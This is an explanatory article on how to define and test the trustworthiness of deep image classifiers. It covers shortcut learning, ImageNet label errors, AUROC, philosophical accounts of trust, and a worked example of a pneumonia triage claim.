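# Trustworthiness assessment of deep image classifiers: what it means and how it is tested

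## How an image classifier works and why accuracy is not enough

A deep image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as breeds of dog, types of vehicle or stages of an eye disease. Developers build them to sort photographs, screen retinal scans and recognise skin conditions. A trustworthiness assessment examines whether people would be right to rely on a classifier for a stated use. Most assessments start from accuracy, the share of test images for which the chosen class matches the label. Accuracy is essential and easy to measure, but two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways, one of which may fail on images from another source.

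### From pixels to a confidence

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones, using adjustable weights. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits this computation into two parts. A feature extractor turns the pixels into features, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarise the image. A final classification layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit.

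Suppose a toy network has two features and three classes, and a photograph of a horse gives the feature values 1.5 and 0.5. The network computes a logit for each class as a weighted sum of those two values. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all three exponentials, here 23.80, so that the results add up to one.

| Class | Weights on the two features | Logit | Exponential | Softmax probability |
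| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 2 and 0 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Car | 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| Boat | −1 and 3 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The network predicts "horse" because that class has the largest probability. This probability, 0.84, is the network's confidence. Because exponentials grow fast, a modest change in a logit changes the confidence considerably. If the horse logit were 4 instead of 3, the confidence would be 0.94.

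The table has no row for "none of these". If a photograph of an aeroplane gave the same two feature values, the network would classify it as a horse with the same 0.84 confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. A softmax output has the form of a probability, but testing is needed to find out whether predictions made with 0.84 confidence are right 84% of the time.

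### Training, validation and test sets

Training sets the weights. For each labelled image, the training program computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the labelled class. The horse photograph above has a loss of 0.17; if its label had been "car", the loss would have been 2.17. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. A higher probability for the labelled class lowers the loss, whichever features of the image produce that probability.

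Developers divide their labelled images into three parts. They use the training set to determine the weights and the validation set to make choices such as how long to train and which of several candidate networks to keep. They reserve the test set for a final measurement, because a large network can fit its training images without doing well on others, and because picking the candidate with the best validation score makes that score a slight overestimate.

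The split between training and test images is usually random. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that both sets then come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Accuracy on an i.i.d. test set is a sound estimate only of accuracy on further images from the same source. If the collection as a whole has a flaw, every part of a random split will have it too.

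A classifier can score well by relying on something other than the object it is supposed to recognise. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag near the bottom edge. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) mapped which pixels drove each decision and found that one classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from a horse picture, and it labelled a picture of a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it. Yet its average precision for horses on the test set was 80.45 out of 100, compared with 81.60 for a deep network that ignored the tag. The test photographs had tags too, so the score barely distinguished the two.

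The tag-reader was an older design, a linear model on top of statistics of local image patches, but deep networks can fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted the class. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number of i.i.d. test pictures could have revealed which one the network used. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation set often contains the same misleading correlations, so a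 developer who selects models by average accuracy may select one that relies on a shortcut.

Images in a collection can share features that people cannot see. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network identified which of three large web collections held-out images came from with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%. Twenty human experts reached 45.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the network's success to image resolution. Each collection has its own mix of original sizes, and resizing everything to one format leaves faint traces. When they grouped the images by content instead, the collections were nearly indistinguishable. These results show that such traces survive in held-out images and that a network can learn them, but not that an ordinary object classifier exploits them.

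### ImageNet-1k and the networks that researchers test on it

Much of the evidence about image classifiers comes from one dataset, ImageNet-1k. It has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. The organisers searched for each class name in several languages on image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. They gathered the validation and test images the same way as the training images and split them at random.

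ImageNet-1k therefore comes close to the i.i.d. ideal but does not fully meet it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) lists a shift between the training and validation sets among the dataset's known defects, along with label errors. The organisers never released the test labels, so "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. More careful researchers, as in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), set aside 50,000 training images for model selection. Others select models on the same images they use to report accuracy. *Growing to See* (2026), for instance, trains seven versions of a final layer and reports the best validation accuracy of the seven. With so many images, this probably inflates the accuracy only slightly, but the figure is no longer a clean test result.

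Two of the four families of network that recur in this literature are convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Convolutional networks* slide small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. *MAPS* (2026) lists ImageNet accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, whose 2012 success opened the deep learning era, 76.1% for the widely used ResNet-50, and 84.1% for the more recent ConvNeXt-Base. *Vision transformers* cut the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them, using weights that depend on the patches' content. One of them, Swin-B, reaches 83.6%.

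*Self-supervised models* may have either architecture, but they learn from large collections of unlabelled images. *PoseBench* (2026) describes one common method, in which a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same image. This produces a feature extractor with no classes attached. To turn it into a classifier, developers either freeze the features and train only a final layer on labelled images (linear probing) or adjust all the weights (fine-tuning). DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised model, reaches 86.6% with a linear probe, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3%, a record for linear probing at the time.

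*Vision-language models* such as CLIP learn from images paired with text and can classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes down the class names, the model converts the names and the image into comparable lists of numbers, and it picks the name whose list is closest to the image's. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* reports 68.4% accuracy for CLIP's ViT-L/14 version, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) lists CLIP-L/14 at 76%. The wording of the class names may account for some of this gap, and an assessment has to record it because it is part of the zero-shot classifier. Chat models that accept images are newer, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tests them on the same ImageNet classes.

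Model families with equal accuracy can differ in how well they handle altered images. Hesse and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers of similar size, and both averaged 81% accuracy. But on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the transformers kept 69% of their accuracy and the convolutional networks 62%. Vision-language models scored lower than comparable supervised networks on ordinary photographs, 74% against 81%. On sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings, they lost no accuracy on average, while the supervised networks lost almost half of theirs.

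Networks with the same architecture and training recipe can still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Any two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. This is a stronger result than the horse tag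 because it does not depend on finding a defect in the data. The training data do not determine how the network will behave on other kinds of images, so its behaviour there depends on the seed.

### Three things that can go wrong after deployment

Suppose a riding school uses the horse classifier to sort its photographs, and then it buys a new camera or somebody uploads drawings. The pictures still show horses, cars and boats, and each still has a correct label, but they no longer resemble the training pictures. This change is called distribution shift, and it matters how much of its accuracy the classifier keeps when it happens.

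When an image belongs to none of the classes a classifier knows, every answer it can give is wrong. Accuracy is meaningless for such an image, and the useful behaviour would be to flag it. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an aeroplane. It may confidently classify the aeroplane as a cat or a dog, because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, and those may be of little use for recognising anything else.

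The third possibility is that a feature that predicted the class in the collected data stops predicting it, even though the camera and the kinds of objects stay the same. For example, the photographer might stop adding copyright tags to the horse pictures, or start adding them to all pictures. A classifier that relied on the tag, a spurious feature, then fails on photographs that look normal to a person. Average accuracy can hide these failures for a long time if most pictures still follow the old pattern.

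Researchers can use "out-of-distribution" both for a drawing of a horse, which the model should classify, and for a photograph of an aeroplane, which it should flag. In practice, the failures also occur together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. A new hospital can have both different equipment and a different token, so the drop in accuracy alone does not reveal the cause. Finding the cause requires tests that change one thing at a time.

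### Measuring a ranking with AUROC

Several of those tests ask whether a score puts cases in the right order. Does confidence tend to be higher for correct predictions than for errors? Do known classes score higher than unknown ones? The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take five predictions, ordered by confidence:

| Confidence | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
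| 0.95 | correct |
| 0.84 | correct |
| 0.70 | wrong |
| 0.60 | correct |
| 0.40 | wrong |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here a correct prediction) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (a wrong prediction), with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. Three correct and two wrong predictions form six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of these pairs. In the sixth, its confidence is 0.60 and the wrong prediction's is 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

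The name comes from a second way to calculate the same number. As a threshold moves down the table step by step, a curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted so far against the share of wrong ones. Here, two thirds of the correct predictions are accepted before any wrong ones, and all of them are accepted once half of the wrong ones have been. The area under the curve is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1, which is again 5/6. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) sets out the general relation.

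AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.83, so a high AUROC does not mean that the confidences are reliable as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied a classifier for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes. Its confidence separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but its wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 80%.

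The AUROC also does not reflect how common errors are. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of a classifier's errors and 10% of its correct predictions. If half of 10,000 predictions are wrong, it flags 4,500 errors and 500 correct predictions, which is a useful list for a human checker. If only 100 are wrong, the AUROC is the same, but the threshold flags 90 errors and 990 correct predictions, so the checker spends most of the day on false alarms.

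## Defining trustworthiness and stating the claim to be tested

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains, is a property of the one being trusted. Either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but their trust was not evidence that she was competent. Similarly, a survey of how much doctors trust a classifier measures the doctors' attitude and does not test the classifier.

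Trusting a system too much or too little does harm. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the problem to the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s. Users tended to follow the advice even when it was clearly wrong. In other cases, operators ignored sound information from control systems, and accidents followed. The review found no agreed definition of "appropriate" trust.

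### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers the most useful account for testing. On this account, people always trust a model to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model with respect to a contract if they believe it can keep that contract and accept the risk of acting on its output. Someone who already knows the answer takes no risk by using the model, so experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

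The contract does not have to guarantee high accuracy. Suppose a two-class model is right half the time, which is no better than chance, but users discover that it is right more often on some kinds of input than on others. They can now rely on it for the inputs where it does better, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. They are trusting their own ability to tell the good answers from the bad ones.

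Trust is *warranted*, in this account, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A user might trust a classifier because it has an attractive interface. This user may often be right, because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But the user would trust the model just as much if somebody secretly made it worse, so the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. Unwarranted trust in a good model does no damage until the user comes across a bad model with an equally attractive interface.

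Warranted trust can have two kinds of grounds. *Intrinsic* grounds concern the model's reasoning. A user may trust a classifier after seeing how it reached its answer, just as a patient may trust a doctor who supports a diagnosis with respected studies. This requires the user to understand the model's actual reasoning and to know roughly what good reasoning on the task looks like. A layperson could follow every step of a small decision tree for a specialist medical task and still have no intrinsic grounds for trusting it, because they couldn't judge whether the steps were medically sound.

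*Extrinsic* grounds concern behaviour, such as a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. They may come from an expert's opinion, the model's results in use, or a test set. Trust of this kind is trust in the testing process. Ideally, only a model capable of keeping the contract could pass the test. According to Jacovi and colleagues, this requires correct labels, representative images, little change in the images over time, and a metric that measures what the contract promises.

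### A classifier that is right for the wrong reasons

On this account, whether the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag is trustworthy depends on the contract. It is trustworthy if the contract is to find horses in further photographs from the same collection, since it does almost as well there as a deep network that ignores the tag. But it misses horses in pictures without the tag, so it is not trustworthy if the contract covers photographs from all sources.

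Suppose a developer had read the test score and trusted the classifier with the wider contract. Replacing the classifier with the deep network would barely have raised the score, so the developer's trust would hardly have changed, even though the deep network was much better able to keep that contract. By the definition above, the trust was therefore largely unwarranted. The testing process was at fault, because it passed a model that could not keep the wider contract. The pixel maps supplied the missing intrinsic evidence by showing that the classifier relied on a copyright tag, which people would not accept as a good reason to call something a horse.

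The case is harder if every horse picture the classifier will ever see has a tag and no other picture does. The tag-reader then always keeps its contract, so it is trustworthy by Jacovi and colleagues' definition. Many philosophers would object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who reliably treats the women on his staff well but is untrustworthy because he does so only to keep them around to fantasise about.

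A machine has no motives, so *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) defines trustworthiness by function instead. An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what it has the function of doing, in the way that it was designed or selected to do it. The developers meant the classifier to recognise horses by how they look, so judged by its design, it works in the wrong way. Judged by how it was selected, however, it works in the right way, because Simion and Kelp also recognise functions that come from a history of successful performance, as *Beyond the algorithm* explains, and the classifier succeeded by reading the tag. Nobody specified in advance which features it should use, so the definition doesn't clearly settle whether it is trustworthy.

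For an assessment, the disagreement matters less than it seems. The reason behind a correct answer matters mainly because it determines when the answers will stop being correct, and few developers can guarantee that photographers' habits won't change. Developers can write the reason into the contract, for example by requiring the same answer with the tag removed. They can also state that the contract holds only while the tags follow the old pattern, and check that they still do.

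### Rival definitions

Other researchers define trustworthiness by properties of the model, not by a contract. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) define it as explainability combined with robustness. They built a generative classifier, which estimates how likely the image would be under each class, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates only how likely each class is given the image. A generative classifier can therefore indicate that an image fits none of its classes.

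The definition leaves out how much harm a confident error does compared with an ordinary one, and their results on ImageNet show that which model is more trustworthy depends on this. The version that gave most weight to modelling the images was wrong on about 1.2% of the predictions it made with at least 99.7% confidence, compared with about 2.0% for a ResNet-50, but its overall accuracy was 67.3%, against 77.4% for the ResNet-50. The generative classifiers were good at detecting abnormal inputs, but they did not show the better accuracy under distribution shift that earlier work had reported on simpler data.

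Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, reduce trustworthiness to a single number, NetTrustScore. They assume that people trust someone less for being confident and wrong, and also for being hesitant and right. If C is the classifier's confidence in an answer, the trust in that answer is

- C to the power α if the answer is correct;
- (1 − C) to the power β if it is wrong.

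The exponents α and β set the size of the reward and the penalty, and both equal 1 in the experiments. NetTrustScore averages these values within each class and then across classes, weighted by how common each class is. Wong and colleagues computed it for four networks on 2,500 ImageNet pictures:

| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
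| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The score ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy does. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) scores right and wrong answers separately and finds a difference that the overall score does not show. On wrong answers alone, MobileNet-V2 scores 0.507 and ResNet-50 scores 0.435, because ResNet-50 is more confident when it errs. This difference would matter to a hospital that uses low confidence to decide which images to send to a doctor.

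A more serious flaw is that the formula can reward a classifier for overstating its confidence. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 is well calibrated, and it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If it always reported complete certainty, it would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.80. Wong and colleagues suggest raising β for clinical uses, to penalize overconfident errors more heavily. But with β at 2, the well-calibrated classifier drops to 0.648 while the overconfident one stays at 0.80. The averages for individual classes are more useful, since they show where a network does badly. All four networks had trouble with "screen" and "monitor". A different proposal avoids rewarding overconfidence by defining trustworthiness as local calibration, meaning that confidence matches accuracy among similar images.

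Public bodies tend to define trustworthiness as a list of qualities. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI sets seven requirements: human control, safety and reliability, protection of personal data, openness about how the system works, fair treatment of groups, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar list, including validity, security and explainability. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness more generally, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The lists include matters that no set of test images can settle, such as whether a patient can obtain redress after an error. They also do not specify how much of each quality is enough, or which takes priority when two conflict.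 Mitja Kara, writing for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI, observes that the broad ideals in such frameworks are often hard to put into practice. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) finds no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means and attributes this to differences in worldview. Even when a study measures many qualities, as Hesse and colleagues' does with nine across 326 models, somebody still has to decide how much each one matters.

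Aviation regulators take a narrower approach, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended to machine learning. The applicant declares the conditions a system will operate in and shows that it performs well enough in them. This approach comes closest to a contract, but applicants can only declare conditions they have thought of. The pneumonia classifier, for example, relied on a hospital's metal token in the X-rays, which nobody would have thought to list as a condition.

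### Whether machines can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers reject describing AI in terms of trust at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust down into five components: the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes that they are competent, is vulnerable to what they do, could feel betrayed by them, and expects them to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. AI systems can satisfy the first three, but that amounts only to reliance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones similarly argued in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, although she allowed that some agents might be artificial. Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy may divert responsibility from the people who build and use it.

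Kelp and Simion reply by distinguishing between predicting what something will do and holding it to a standard. If a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day, you may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but he doesn't owe you them. By contrast, there are facts about what a machine with a function *should* do. On this view, people can reasonably hold a diagnostic system to a standard, and so can trust it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) questions whether a tool can have the commitments and obligations this reply requires.

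Other replies tie trust in AI less closely to trust between people. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that trusting something can mean no longer asking whether it will work, as when climbers trust a rope. *Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core, and includes ethical considerations in its notion of trust in AI.

Ryan's objection is a serious argument against using the word, but it changes little about how classifiers are tested. He accepts that people rely on AI and that some systems are more competent than others, so both sides need to know whether it is reasonable to rely on a given classifier. His worry about responsibility does mean that a contract should name the people who answer for the classifier.

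The claim should also name the task. Critics of Kelp and Simion pointed out that YouTube's recommender system might fulfil its function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion replied that it would then be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. They also require a system to fulfil its function only in normal conditions. For a classifier, this means its operational domain, the images and conditions for which it is meant.

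### From a definition to a claim

A contract can be tested once someone writes it as a claim that states what the classifier is relied on to do, on which images, and with what permitted error. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) gives numerical examples of contracts, such as keeping accuracy above 90% or the false-positive rate at or below 7.5% across demographic groups. He also treats trustworthiness as a level that changes over time. In a toy example, the level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 when it is lower. The level may fall as conditions change and jump when developers retrain the model. A claim therefore applies to one version of a classifier and needs an expiry date.

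A single accuracy threshold is rarely enough, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and missing one case is as bad as raising 19 false alarms.

| Classifier | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, in false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "no pneumonia" | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,900 |
| Flags fewer X-rays | 10 | 90 | 90.0% | 280 |
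| Flags more X-rays | 5 | 180 | 81.5% | 275 |

The useless classifier ties for the highest accuracy, and the least accurate one does the least harm. The harm assigned to each kind of error also determines when to flag an X-ray. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the average harm is 19p for leaving the X-ray unflagged and 1 − p for flagging it. Flagging is therefore less harmful whenever p is above 5%. This threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which is one reason to test calibration.

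Averages can hide a group of patients for whom the classifier works badly, so the claim has to list the groups that matter, specify what the classifier should achieve in each, and set limits. Jacovi and colleagues note that fairness has several formal measures, which cannot all be satisfied together. For pneumonia, a hospital might prioritize finding the same share of cases in every group and accept some difference in false alarms.

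The hospital should fix every threshold before it sees the test results. If it tries 20 thresholds on the test images and reports the best one, the result will be too optimistic, just as it is when developers select a network by its test score. Without a pass mark set in advance, the hospital could also easily decide afterwards that whatever the classifier achieved was good enough.

Some classifiers can abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the image to a person. Abstaining can make the results look better than they are. Suppose a classifier abstains on 40 of 100 patients with pneumonia and flags 57 of the other 60. Its sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases it flags, is 95% on the images it answered. But it flagged only 57 of all 100 patients, and the 40 it abstained on depend on how soon a doctor looks at their X-rays. The claim should therefore limit how often the classifier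 may abstain and state who reads the images it passes on.

### A sample claim

Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumonia classifier developed elsewhere to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist reads first. A claim for this use could look as follows. All numbers are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to justify its own.

| Part of the claim | Commitment (all numbers illustrative) |
| --- | --- |
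| Use | Version 2.1 sorts X-rays from the emergency department. A radiologist reads flagged X-rays within one hour and all others within 24 hours. |
| Operational domain | Frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, taken in 2027 on the hospital's present fixed and portable scanners. |
| Correct answer | The agreed reading of two radiologists who have not seen the classifier's output. A third settles disagreements. |
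| Cost of errors | One missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. The classifier flags an X-ray when it puts the probability of pneumonia above 5%. |
| Overall limits | Of the X-rays it answers, the classifier flags at least 95% of those with pneumonia and at most 20% of those without. |
| Limits for each group | At least 90% and at most 30%, for women, men, patients under 65, patients of 65 or over, fixed scanners and portable scanners. |
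| Reasons | Covering text, tokens and other markers on the X-ray changes the answer in at most 1% of cases. |
| Abstention | The classifier abstains on at most 10% of X-rays overall and 15% in any group. A radiologist reads these within one hour. |
| Images outside the domain | The classifier abstains on at least 95% of children's X-rays, side views and images of other body parts that reach it by mistake. |
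| Standard of evidence | For each limit, the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the test result) has to lie on the right side. |
| Responsibility and expiry | The head of radiology answers for the claim. It lapses at the end of 2027, or earlier if the developers retrain the classifier or the hospital buys a new scanner. |

Results from the hospital where the developers built the classifier cannot establish this claim, because that hospital's X-rays are outside the operational domain. The results are still useful for deciding whether a local test is worth the effort.

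The limits for each group also help to expose a classifier that relies on the wrong reasons. Recognising hospitals by their metal tokens would not help a classifier here, because the token appears on every X-ray. But if staff use portable scanners for the sickest patients, signs of a portable scanner predict pneumonia, and a classifier could rely on those. Suppose that of every 100 pneumonia patients, 80 are X-rayed on a portable scanner and 20 on a fixed one, and that the classifier flags 79 of the 80 and 17 of the 20. Its overall sensitivity is 96%, which is within the limit, but its sensitivity on fixed scanners is 85%, which is outside it.

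A small test could easily miss this. With only 20 pneumonia patients from fixed scanners, a classifier whose true sensitivity is 85% will flag at least 18 of them about 40% of the time, giving a measured sensitivity of 90% or more. Under the claim's standard of evidence, the hospital cannot accept such a result, so it has to work out beforehand how many X-rays it needs from each group.

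## Checking the test set: labels, sampling and size

The sample claim requires the classifier to flag at least 95% of the X-rays that show pneumonia. Suppose the hospital tests it on 200 X-rays labelled as pneumonia, and 10 of those labels are wrong. A flawless classifier would flag only the other 190, for a measured sensitivity of 95%. The confidence interval would reach below the limit, so the hospital would reject the classifier because of the label errors. Label errors can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is, if it learned from labels with the same mistakes and repeats them.

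### Wrong and missing labels

ImageNet gives an idea of how common such errors are. The workers who first labeled it voted on only one class name per picture, so nobody recorded what else was in it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* presents ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. They first looked at the pictures in each class and wrote a definition that fitted them, because the official names were often misleading. For example, the class officially for spikes of grain consists mostly of corn on the cob. The annotators then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to an ImageNet class, with suggestions from several models on screen.

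About 12% of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotations. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and one labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class and are therefore really unknown-class images. Also, 33.3% of images have several valid labels. If a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard and a desk, a classifier that answers "computer keyboard" is correct but is marked wrong under the original labels.

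ReImageNet accepts any valid label as correct and leaves out images that have no ImageNet class. The scores on the remaining 48,114 images change as follows.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | New labels, on images with one valid label where the original was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Chat model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
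| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The models that depend least on ImageNet's training labels gain the most. The order also reverses in the last column, where the original label was wrong, with the chat model doing best and EVA-02 worst.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compared models under the old labels and an earlier version of the new ones, which covered 31,250 images in 625 classes. With the new labels, GPT-4o, an older chat model, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02 went from 90.1% to 90.0%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. EVA-02's score barely changed because 5.8% of its answers were correct only by the old labels and 5.7% only by the new ones. Probably the training labels contain the same kinds of error as the validation labels, and EVA-02 learned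 to repeat them. Part of GPT-4o's gain comes from the scoring, since the study counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no ImageNet class. But the complete relabelling left those images out, and the chat models it tested still gained 5 to 6 points.

The question format affected the score even more than the labels did. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o picked the original label 99.6% of the time when the other three options were random classes. Its score fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 classes. A multiple-choice score therefore cannot support a claim about how well a model classifies images from a full list of classes.

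The new labels contain errors too. Annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, with the models' answers and both sets of labels anonymized. In about half of the cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or alongside their own. Some may have accepted a plausible suggestion too readily, but this still suggests that careful people had missed a lot. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with an earlier relabelling, ReaL, and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The share of original labels judged wrong is 11.1% in ReImageNet, excluding images its annotators were unsure about, and 15.7% in ReaL. So the rate depends on who relabels the images and how strictly they define the classes.

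### Why hard test sets collect wrong labels

When most models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models still get wrong. Guo calls this a failure screen. But a correct prediction also counts as an error if the image's label is wrong. To measure the effect, Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels over the validation images and used ReImageNet to count the wrong labels among the images marked as errors.

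| Images kept | Approximate number | Share with a wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 50,000 | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 11,500 | 28% |
| Those that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong | 5,700 | 42% |
| Those that all 66 get wrong | 1,900 | 61% |

Guo's counts also show that wrong labels are more concentrated among the images that more classifiers miss. ResNet-50 missed the original label on about 59% of the mislabelled images and 19% of the correctly labelled ones, a ratio of three to one. All 66 classifiers missed it on 21% of the mislabelled images but only 1.6% of the others, a ratio of about thirteen to one. The ratio grows because at least one of the 66 will usually get a hard image right, whereas a classifier is marked correct on a mislabelled image only if it predicts the same wrong label. Each time the number of images still missed by every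 classifier halved, the share of wrong labels among them grew by a factor of about 1.4. Of the images that all 66 missed, only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a hard benchmark is meant to contain.

Published benchmarks also contain mislabelled images. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. According to ReImageNet, 32% of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct label among their accepted answers. In ImageNetV2, a later dataset collected in the same way as ImageNet, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled.

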